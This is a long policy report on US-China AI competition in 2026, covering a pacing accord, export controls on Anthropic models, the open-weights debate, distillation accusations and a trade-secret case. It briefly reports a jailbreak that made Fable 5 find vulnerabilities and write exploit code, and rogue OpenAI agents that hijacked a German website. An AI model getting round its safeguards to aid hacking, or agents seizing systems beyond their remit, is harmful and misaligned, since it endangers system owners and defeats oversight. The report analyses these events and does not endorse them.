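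The accord comes close to Amodei's first step, though it provides for visiting auditors rather than auditors with an employee's access. It contains nothing like his second step, since companies agreed to check their models more carefully but not to develop them more slowly. Seventeen days after dismissing the warnings in Ireland, Trump had accepted that frontier models need outside scrutiny, as long as it did not threaten the US lead.

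Trump also said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, without naming members or explaining what powers it would have. An AI task force of administration officials has since followed up on the accord. It met the signatory companies on 3 December and announced deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company is to form its internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. Committees of the companies' boards should aim to review compliance by the same January date. These dates make the accord more than symbolic because people will be able to see which companies miss them, although the announcement did not mention any penalty.

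In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) proposed that Congress require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing more generally. He praised the incident channel with China and wanted to keep export controls. He still rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

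In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi objects that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to set a good example, and that this encourages others to race too. Amodei concedes part of this, writing that being ahead gives his company more influence over its competitors' safety practices but also speeds up the whole field. He answers that Anthropic has at times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Outsiders cannot easily judge whether those sacrifices outweigh the acceleration.

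### Can rivals in a race cooperate?

The events of autumn 2026 are good evidence that governments can cooperate on AI even when they see it as a race. Bessent said in September that nothing would matter if China won, and then helped create the dialogue with Vice Premier He Lifeng. Trump talked about both winning and joint guardrails at the same press conference.

But the two countries cooperated only where it did not affect the lead. Bessent said that keeping humans in charge of major military operations had "nothing to do with competition". In the same interview, he said that American laboratories had to stay ahead because this was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The Commerce Department's rule on rented chips, which Bessent's department had helped to write, took effect in the week of the Shenzhen meeting. A hotline does not slow either country's progress, but pacing would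 slow the United States to some extent, and Trump refused it.

The race frame may not be the main reason for that refusal. Trump thought the danger was a hoax. Also, neither government has a proven way to check how fast the other's laboratories are developing AI in secret, and even governments that trusted each other moderately well would want one. The cooperation may not reflect concern about AI either. Both leaders wanted to preserve a trade truce that expires in January 2027, and an AI dialogue is an easy way to show that they are getting along. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* quotes the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero, who thought Beijing was trying to stop further export controls.

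The race frame does seem to obstruct cooperation in Amodei's own plan. The less he expects China to cooperate, the larger the lead he needs, and so the more he wants to restrict China's access to chips. Those restrictions give Beijing a reason to treat any talk of pacing as an attempt to hold it back. An agreement on pace would probably have to give China something in return, and chips are the obvious thing to offer. Amodei does not want to do that, because China would then be closer to overtaking if it broke the agreement.

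The incident channel will be an early test. To use it, a government must admit to its rival that one of its companies has lost control of a model, and it must first know about the incident. In September Reuters reported that rogue OpenAI agents had also hijacked a German website and turned it into a bulletin board for other agents, and that OpenAI had kept this quiet while it dealt with the Hugging Face breach.

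## Whether to release model weights and who may use American models

People who want America to win the AI race can argue either for restricting access to models or for sharing them. In June 2026 the US government cut foreigners off from two of Anthropic's models, reportedly in part because it feared that China would get access to them. Six weeks later, technology companies urged the government not to stop developers from releasing models openly, arguing that American leadership depended on openness.

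The philosopher Nick Bostrom explored this tension in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He distinguished several things a developer might share, including code, scientific results, data, safety methods and goals. In the short run he expected sharing to do mostly good, because more people can use what already exists. He was less sure about the long run, because sharing code and science may speed up the whole field and help competitors catch up, and a developer with a small lead has little time for safety. If a safety method takes six months and the nearest rival is three months behind, the leader cannot use the method and stay in front. Amodei's limit on pacing follows the same logic.

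Bostrom also saw benefits in openness, which makes it harder for a small group to keep the gains from AI to itself and lets outsiders examine what developers are doing. He thought openness about safety methods and goals was probably good in both the short and long run, while openness about code and science could make the competition more dangerous. Releasing weights makes a model partially open, since outsiders can use and study it but often don't get its training data.

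A leader in AI has more to lose from sharing its model weights than a follower does. By 2026 companies roughly followed this pattern. OpenAI and Anthropic sold access to their best models and kept the weights secret, while Moonshot and DeepSeek published theirs.

### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), asking companies to show the government their strongest models early. In it, he attributes American leadership partly to a refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation" and says that better cybersecurity will strengthen America's "global AI dominance".

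Under the order, the government develops secret tests of models' hacking abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", whom they choose together with officials. All of this is voluntary, and the order expressly does not authorise requiring developers to get a licence or clearance before releasing a model.

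An earlier draft gave the government 90 days of access to new models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Trump abandoned that draft in May. The website Tech Jacks Solutions reports that he worried about American competitiveness. If so, the argument that America could fall behind may have cut the government's access from 90 days to 30. The argument was not very strong here, since a short delay before release would reduce the American lead only slightly.

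The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that some of the order's tasks resemble those in the Biden order on AI that Trump had revoked.

### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The voluntary approach lasted ten days. On 9 June Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, was available to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations that use it to defend computer systems.

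On the afternoon of 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny both models to all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. This included the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5*, it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

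The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and used it to make the model identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. RANE (2026) says the report made the White House worry about China's access to the model.

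#### Is using a chatbot an export?

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export and takes effect without public consultation. Officials had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but this was the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model, according to Rozenshtein (2026) in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*.

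Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but applied to nearly all foreigners, including Canadians. The letter also did not explain what military-intelligence use the models would serve.

A more basic problem is that using a model may not count as an export. Under American rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's home country. A foreign engineer at Anthropic who works directly with the weights probably does receive technology. But a customer sends questions and gets answers while the weights stay on the company's servers. The Commerce Department said in 2016 that potential access to technology was not a release, and it has traditionally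 treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

The government could reply that customers can extract some of a model's abilities through distillation, so access gradually gives the technology away. Rozenshtein offers another theory, that a single answer could count as technology if it contained information needed to develop a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks. But the letter restricted whole models, not particular answers. Harvard Law Review concludes that the legal basis was new and uncertain. At least one company, Legion Legaltech, sued.

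#### Critics and defenders

David Sacks, who had left his White House post by then, defended the order as a last resort. He said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused even though the jailbreak could turn Fable 5 into a cyber weapon.

Anthropic said the technique had revealed only minor vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. In its tests, every model could produce the code from the one demonstration of an attack, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. If that is right, a Chinese company was already offering the capability that the order kept from China. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had good reason to play down the problem, but others can fairly easily check a claim about publicly available models.

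Some critics suspected that the June order reflected a grudge against Anthropic. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in February, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that he had been right to throw the company out. Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models from other companies. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* objects that the public could not tell what threat the order was meant to address. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reports that officials also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. This counts somewhat against the grudge theory, although it was a request and not an order like the one Anthropic received.

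Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law. It also said that applying the June standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

#### How the controls ended

On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. According to Tech Policy Press, the permission covered their foreign employees. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

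Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocks more harmless programming requests. The company had promised to report security risks and malicious use, and to work with officials on releasing current and future models. The Commerce Department reserved the right to restore the controls if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed, according to Cyber Security News (2026).

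In Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick says that his department worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5" and strengthen American leadership in AI. The word "approve" is awkward because Trump's order, four weeks earlier, had ruled out using its voluntary scheme as a basis for mandatory clearance. In mid-July two people told CNBC that the administration was deciding which organisations could use the newest frontier models, a choice that companies had previously made themselves. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that a White House official denied that the administration approved releases.

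A short interruption is worth accepting to close a real security hole if winning the race means staying ahead of China in hacking. It does more harm if winning means that the world runs on American technology, because foreign customers had just learned that Washington could switch off an American model overnight, whereas nobody can switch off weights that customers have already downloaded.

### Kimi K3 and the open-weights letter

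Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July and published its weights on the 27th. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* acknowledges that the model still trailed the best American ones, but it alarmed officials because American businesses could now get something nearly as good for much less money. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, accused Moonshot of copying Fable 5, which the company denied.

Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, spent several weeks debating the response with Bessent and Lutnick. They considered sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese developers of open models, according to a New York Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. Another idea was to use security warnings and government purchasing rules to discourage businesses from adopting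 Chinese models, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026).

Much of the industry objected. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July, had 235 signatories by early August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). They included Nvidia, Google, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI, which signed a little later. The letter never mentions China, although Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) says the Chinese model Kimi K3 triggered the campaign. The signatories also include Siemens and SAP of Germany, Mistral of France and Sakana AI of Japan, which presumably care more about access to cheap, adaptable models than about American leadership.

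#### The case for openness

The companies define leadership as widespread use of AI, and write that America will win by getting it into factories, hospitals, farms and classrooms, not by having one frontier model. Open weights help because a business can adapt a model to its needs, keep its data on its own computers and pay frontier prices only for the hardest tasks. Open weights also keep customers from depending on one supplier.

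The companies warn that premature restrictions could drive innovation overseas. *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (Brookings, 2026) makes the same argument more directly, saying that rules penalising open models would cede global leadership in them to other countries. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which signed the letter, says on its website that Alibaba's Qwen models had passed 700 million downloads on Hugging Face by January 2026, and concludes that China leads in open AI. Downloads overstate use, since one developer can download a model many times, but they do show which models interest developers.

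This gives American officials a good reason to want strong American open models, but less reason to protect Chinese ones, which spread Chinese technology. The signatories avoid this difficulty by defending open weights in general.

#### The case against

Two groups might benefit from open weights at America's expense: rival governments, and criminals or terrorists.

A rival government can use an American open model without permission. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted an early version of Meta's Llama for military purposes. Meta replied that a single outdated model was irrelevant, given how much China was investing in its own AI. That argument is stronger now that the best open models are Chinese, because the Chinese army has little need for an inferior American one, but it would be weaker if an American company published the weights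 of its best model.

Criminal use is a more serious worry, because users can retrain an open model to remove its safeguards and the developer cannot monitor what they do with it. Anthropic could fix Fable 5 within weeks because the model ran on computers it controlled, but Moonshot cannot recall copies of Kimi K3. The letter concedes that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. It argues that defenders need comparable models because attackers will have advanced AI anyway, and that many outside researchers will find more flaws than one company could.

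The size of large models provides some protection against misuse for now. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its weights take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). That is more than the combined memory of a server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, so few people can run the full model on equipment they own. But criminals can rent servers or use smaller models, so a model's size is mostly an inconvenience for anyone with money.

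Amodei did not sign the letter, and some people accused him of wanting to ban open models to protect his business. In a reply published by Anthropic on 27 July, he says that he has never advocated a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. His main fear is still that an authoritarian government will have the most powerful AI. He argues that this danger doesn't depend on whether the government publishes the weights, since the worst model might be one that China trains in secret for its army. He also argues that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop criminals, because legitimate businesses are unlikely to launch attacks.

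Amodei wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, along with the curbs on chips and distillation that he also sought in September. The New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals. That report is compatible with Amodei's position, since the measures he supports would hurt Chinese companies without banning open weights.

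Amodei also doubts that access always helps defenders as much as attackers. A company can repair software quickly once an AI model finds a fault, but if a model helped somebody make a pandemic virus from common materials, developing and distributing a vaccine could take years. This is a good objection to the letter, which mainly discusses computer security, and a reason to test models for biological dangers before release, whatever country they come from.

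### What Washington has decided since

The administration backed away from broad restrictions and said it would concentrate on making American models more competitive. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October it had not put Chinese open-weight companies on its trade blacklist over distillation. Industry officials had expected no drastic action before Xi's visit in September, so the letter may not be the only reason for the administration's restraint.

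On 4 August officials showed companies the testing framework that Trump's June order had called for. It left out open-weight models, both American (Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026)) and Chinese (The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*). The voluntary tests are supposed to cover only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities, though Xinhua reports that open models might be included later if they become much more capable.

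This seems backwards as a safety policy, because the government tests models that companies can still withdraw but exempts open models, which nobody can withdraw once their weights are published. The practical excuse for exempting Chinese models is that Chinese companies would be unlikely to volunteer for testing, and American officials can download and test published weights without permission. But testing after publication comes too late to prevent misuse, and the excuse does not apply to American open models.

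The US government has restricted its own use of Chinese AI. In late July the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove them from their systems, along with other companies' products developed using DeepSeek. It published notice of the order in October. The reasons quoted in TechRadar's *DeepSeek AI tools banned from US government agency systems* include the Chinese authorities' access to data and the possibility that the models contain malware. The first concern applies mainly to DeepSeek's own app and online service. An agency that runs the weights on its own isolated servers need not send any data to China, though the model could still have hidden weaknesses. The Chinese government accused the US of stretching the idea of national security, according to Boston 25 News' *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI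 from government systems*.

In November officials were considering a milder measure that would require private companies to disclose publicly that they use Chinese models. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) reports that the aim is to discourage use of the models without angering industry or Beijing. Disclosure might deter a bank or a defence supplier, but it would probably matter less to a start-up whose customers mostly care about price.

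### Why China favours open weights

Chinese companies gain foreign users by publishing weights. A business in Europe or India may hesitate to send its data to a server in China, but it can run an open model on its own computers and examine how it behaves. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) says that openness has won Chinese developers trust, recognition and worldwide adoption, at the cost of revenue. Moonshot's licence for the earlier Kimi K2, for example, let very large commercial users have the model for free but required them to display the name "Kimi K2" prominently in their products.

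Releasing open weights also helps companies that are short of chips, because users supply their own computing power. A company that sells access to a model has to supply it for every answer. Open weights save chips only for running the model, and Moonshot still needs them to train the next one.

The Chinese government has its own reasons to want companies to give away good models. Free models make its talk of AI as a public good more believable, and openness suits a country that is behind, as Bostrom's analysis implies. But some of the companies' motives have little to do with national strategy. According to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, Moonshot wants to speed up the use of advanced AI and promote research on AGI.

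### Signs that Beijing's support is narrowing

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI. The list includes the weights and source code of some large models. *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes the rule as covering models trained on "important data" that also have at least 2 trillion parameters or rank among the world's top ten on measures such as performance and usage. "Important data" means data whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) presents the size and ranking limits as separate grounds for control, and adds a limit on training computation. On that reading, the rule would cover Kimi K3, which has more than 2 trillion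 parameters, whatever data Moonshot used to train it.

The draft restricts open models less than this suggests. It exempts open-source technology that is already public and promises simpler procedures, such as automatic licences, for other exports of open-source AI. Foreigners could also keep using Chinese models through websites and apps, whereas the American order of June treated the use of a model on Anthropic's servers as an export. But China would count installing a covered model abroad as an export. Even an automatic licence would give the government a record of what companies publish and a procedure it could later tighten.

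China's commerce ministry says its proposed export controls on AI are meant to prevent attacks on critical infrastructure and keep AI under human control, which is close to the American argument against unrestricted release. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that the ministry calls the revision of its control list routine and says it is not directed at any country. But according to ChinaTalk, exporters had to start registering the listed technologies immediately, before the rules were final, which no earlier revision had required. ChinaTalk also notes that in recent years the list has mostly covered technologies that China dominates and can use as leverage, such as rare earth processing. Adding AI models suggests that some officials now think China's models are worth withholding.

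The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. On 4 November, while companies were waiting for the final rules, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

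## Gathering technical intelligence on rivals: the dispute over distillation

China's draft export controls would limit what foreigners can learn from Chinese models, while American officials spent much of 2026 complaining that Chinese developers learn too much from American ones. Whether this learning is theft depends on the methods the developers use.

| Activity | Example | How governments usually treat it |
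|---|---|---|
| Studying published work | Reading DeepSeek's technical reports or running Kimi K3 | Legal, often encouraged |
| Distillation | Training a model on Claude's answers | Legal as a technique, but may break the supplier's terms |
| Theft of secrets or weights | An employee copies confidential files | A crime |
| State monitoring of foreign projects | An intelligence agency tracks a rival's laboratories | Governments order their own agencies to do it and try to stop foreign ones |

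Distillation is hard to judge because AI companies sell the answers that their competitors train on. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of those answers to build competing models, but breaking a supplier's terms is usually a contract dispute. The breach looks worse when the customer has also lied about their identity or location, as a customer in China might do to use Claude, since Anthropic does not sell access there.

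Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, wants Washington to punish large-scale fraud rather than ban distillation itself. He argues that nobody could enforce a ban, since any customer who can see a model's answers can turn them into training data.

### Anthropic's accusation

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of extracting Claude's abilities. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with the model. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these, Moonshot for 3.4 million, and DeepSeek, the most famous of the three, for about 150,000, or less than 1%.

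Anthropic says it traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers and matched details of Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It caught MiniMax while the company was still training its model. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that version within 24 hours. DeepSeek had Claude write inoffensive replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders, and Anthropic thinks it wanted them to teach its own models to avoid censored subjects.

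This evidence is fairly specific, and Anthropic says other companies saw the same activity in some cases. But Anthropic described the evidence without publishing the underlying records, so outsiders cannot verify much of it.

Anthropic also used the accusation to defend chip controls. It argued that people are wrong to see rapid Chinese progress as proof that the controls have failed, because much of it comes from copying, and copying on this scale also needs advanced chips. This may be right, but it is convenient for supporters of the controls, who can use it to explain away almost any Chinese success.

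OpenAI made a similar complaint that month. It told the House committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security.

### The advisory of 8 September

The US government took up the complaint after Moonshot launched Kimi K3. On 21 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said officials were finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones, Fedasiuk reports. Two days later Bessent wrote that sanctions and additions to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist, would be "on the table" for covert distillation that amounted to intellectual property theft.

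On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, jointly published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of running such campaigns, and described distillation as the core of these companies' strategy rather than a supplement to it. They also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading, saying it leaves out the cost of the data the company obtained through distillation.

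The agencies advised American companies to watch for suspicious patterns, share information with each other, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. An honest customer whom a company wrongly suspected would then get worse answers without knowing it.

Associated Press' *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) notes that the advisory contained more detail than earlier American accusations. The agencies say that DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September, long after R1 appeared. DeepSeek did update R1 and V3, so the agencies may have meant later versions, but then their dates are wrong.

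The agencies also say that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Because of the June export controls, Fable 5 had been available for only a few weeks when Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July. A company can collect many of a model's answers in that time, but they could probably have affected only the last stages of training. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that Moonshot denies the improvements came from distillation and credits changes to Kimi K3's architecture.

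The advisory's most political claim is that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". The agencies did not say that Beijing ordered or helped with the campaigns. Chinese officials almost certainly knew of the allegations by September, because Anthropic had published its own in February and American officials had raised the subject with Chinese regulators at meetings in Chengdu in July. The claim matters more if it means that Chinese officials knew of the campaigns from the start, which the agencies date to late 2024.

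### Beijing's reply

China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day that the accusations were groundless. It called distillation a common practice that American companies use too, accused Washington of double standards, and promised "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used the issue as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, adds that the advisory provided no evidence. The article cites the ministry's July statement that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, but does not name any.

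The ministry is right that distillation is common, and both Anthropic and the American agencies call it legitimate in itself. But this does not address the accusation about fraudulent accounts. American developers have Moonshot's permission to learn from Kimi K3, because Moonshot published the weights for others to use. A closer parallel would be an American company using false identities to train on a closed Chinese model without permission.

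The charge of double standards is stronger when it concerns American companies' own training data. OpenAI objects when competitors train on its models' output without permission, yet it has asked the US government to protect its freedom to train on other people's copyrighted work.

### What 300 Chinese documents show

In November, Reuters journalists reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents for *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. They concluded that distillation of American models had spread from academic experiments to ordinary industrial use, and that companies were writing software to automate it and hiring specialists to prepare the data.

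In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described training Alibaba's Qwen further on answers from OpenAI's o1. They selected about 5,000 answers, had a smaller OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages. They warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on others' breakthroughs. Alibaba's researchers reported in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese.

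The Shanghai project also shows why the number of exchanges is a poor measure of what a company gained. DeepSeek had 150,000 exchanges to MiniMax's 13 million, but that is still 30 times the number of answers the university selected.

Chinese officials encourage distillation. In January 2026 eight government agencies published a policy on AI in manufacturing that supports distillation for industrial use, and Shanghai and Shenzhen have promoted techniques that reduce the need for computing power. But a factory can follow this advice by distilling a large Chinese model into a smaller one. Reuters found no document in which the government told companies to distil American models.

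Reuters does not explain how it chose the 300 documents it reviewed, so they cannot show how common the practice is or how much it contributed to any particular model. Published documents are also unlikely to reveal what people want to hide. The papers are better evidence of attitudes, because researchers who named OpenAI's models as the source of their data evidently did not expect to get into trouble at home.

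Reuters' sources disagreed about how much distillation matters. An American official said Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one of several factors, along with engineering and better algorithms. Fedasiuk, who supports sanctions for fraud, holds a view similar to theirs and attributes R1's efficiency mainly to a change in how DeepSeek used reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

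### Awareness, tolerance, encouragement and direction

Knowing about distillation, approving of it and ordering it are three separate accusations against Beijing, each more serious than the last. The public evidence is weaker for each more serious accusation.

| Beijing's possible role | What it means | Public evidence on unauthorised distillation of American models |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Officials know that companies do it | Strong from July 2026, weaker for earlier years |
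| Tolerance | They know and let it continue | Fairly strong |
| Encouragement | They recommend or reward it | Weak, since policies support distillation in general |
| Direction | They order it | Reuters found none |

The best evidence of tolerance is the position the Chinese side took in Chengdu. According to an American official, it defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no specific commitments. Chinese developers have since asked the industry ministry where ordinary use of foreign models ends and organised collection of training data begins, which they would have had less need to do if they were acting on government orders.

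American agencies may have secret evidence of a closer connection. The idea of encouragement also has some indirect support. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which investigated Chinese models jointly with the House committee on China, says that state funds and subsidised computing power help the leading Chinese developers sustain heavy losses. But a government that wants strong AI companies would provide this support even if none of them had copied Claude.

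If Beijing merely tolerates unauthorised distillation, it could agree to restrain companies as part of a wider deal without giving up much. If it directs the campaigns, it would be giving up a national programme, and Washington would have less reason to believe a promise to stop.

### Why the sanctions have not come

Zhou reported that Bessent's threat had still not led to any listings by mid-October. According to Reuters' *US holds off blacklisting China’s DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* (2026), a committee of several agencies had already approved DeepSeek for the Entity List in 2025, along with more than 100 other companies that officials considered security risks. The Commerce Department did not add them because it did not want to increase tensions with Beijing. Kevin Kurland, a former Commerce official, complained that trade policy was overshadowing national security.

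In this case, the race argument was prominent but had little effect. Bessent was warning that nothing would matter if China won, while his government was postponing a fairly ordinary measure against the best-known Chinese competitor to protect a trade truce.

Adding a company to the Entity List may not achieve much. The House committees note that Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, was already on the list when it released what an American government institute judged to be the most capable open-weight model for hacking. American AI companies have done more than the government to stop distillation. Lin reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both say they have disrupted attempts to extract their models' abilities, and that OpenAI linked some of the activity to people associated with Moonshot.

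### The case of Linwei Ding

Proving a connection to the Chinese government is difficult in court, even when a theft is not in doubt. Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen, joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer. In May 2022 he began copying confidential files to a personal account. They concerned the chips, networking equipment and software with which Google trains large AI models, and came to more than 2,000 pages, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*

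While employed at Google, Ding founded a company in China called Zhisuan. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that a document he circulated in November 2023 mentioned experience with Google's computing platform and said "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors said an intern used Ding's identity card to make it look as if he was at the office in California.

In January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google engineer of seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The US Department of Justice said in *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* that he had stolen the trade secrets to benefit China.

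In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions. To prove economic espionage, prosecutors must show that the thief intended or knew his actions would benefit a foreign government, and Chhabria found too little evidence of this, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He considered Ding's state of mind between May 2022 and April 2023. Ding applied to a Chinese government talent-recruitment programme, but apparently after that period.

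The convictions for stealing trade secrets stood. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, above the standard range of zero to six months, and called the theft "systematic" and "brazen". The Justice Department is appealing against the loss of the espionage convictions, and Ding is appealing against the remaining convictions, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

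On 19 October, without waiting for the appeals, the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, the Chinese start-up investor MiraclePlus and three related firms, as Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports. The department said MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan early funding in return for a stake. MiraclePlus denies having invested, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* (2026). China's commerce ministry called the sanctions "egregious" and said the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen secrets.

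The sanctions rest on a 2023 law on the theft of American trade secrets, so officials could act without showing that anyone in Beijing was involved. Using the same law against distillation would be harder, because Anthropic sells Claude's answers to millions of people, whereas Google kept its chip designs secret. Officials would have a stronger case if a company had extracted something Anthropic deliberately hides, such as Claude's full reasoning.

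Stealing weights would be more serious than either, because the thief would get the whole model. On the day of the September advisory, Google's security researchers reported that hackers were increasingly targeting private AI models and their source code, according to CNN.

### What Washington asks its own side to learn

In America's AI Action Plan, a public document, the White House directs the intelligence agencies, the Energy Department, CAISI and two White House bodies to "prioritize, collect, and distribute intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects" that could affect national security. It does not say what methods they should use or which companies they should watch. The plan also calls for preventing others from stealing American technology.

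American officials have long defended this combination by distinguishing spying for national security from stealing for companies' profit. In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" hacking to steal business secrets for its companies' advantage. The promise did not cover ordinary espionage. Under that wording, a government would break the promise if it helped a company steal secrets, but not if it merely knew about the theft.

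Frontier AI makes it harder to maintain the distinction between gathering intelligence for national security and gathering it for commercial advantage, because the same model can write advertisements and help an army choose targets. An American agency that learned how DeepSeek trains its models could justify doing so as defence, but the knowledge would also be valuable to OpenAI.

Much of what the agencies want to know is public. A researcher at the think tank IAPS welcomed the plan's call for monitoring because DeepSeek had caught many policymakers off guard. Some people had pointed out the company's importance in open sources months earlier, and reading those sources more closely would have prevented the surprise. Secret collection is more useful for models that companies have not released. In The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* (2026), a security specialist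 said that outsiders can see little of these models, so the real gap could be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest.

Washington does not treat American companies' learning from Chinese open models as theft. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has said that American companies should "absolutely" use such models when the price is better. The House committees asked Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, about their use of Chinese models because they were worried about security and dependence, not about whether the companies were taking Chinese technology. They found that American firms are helping to supply the data that trains Chinese models.

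### Being watched as a condition of agreement

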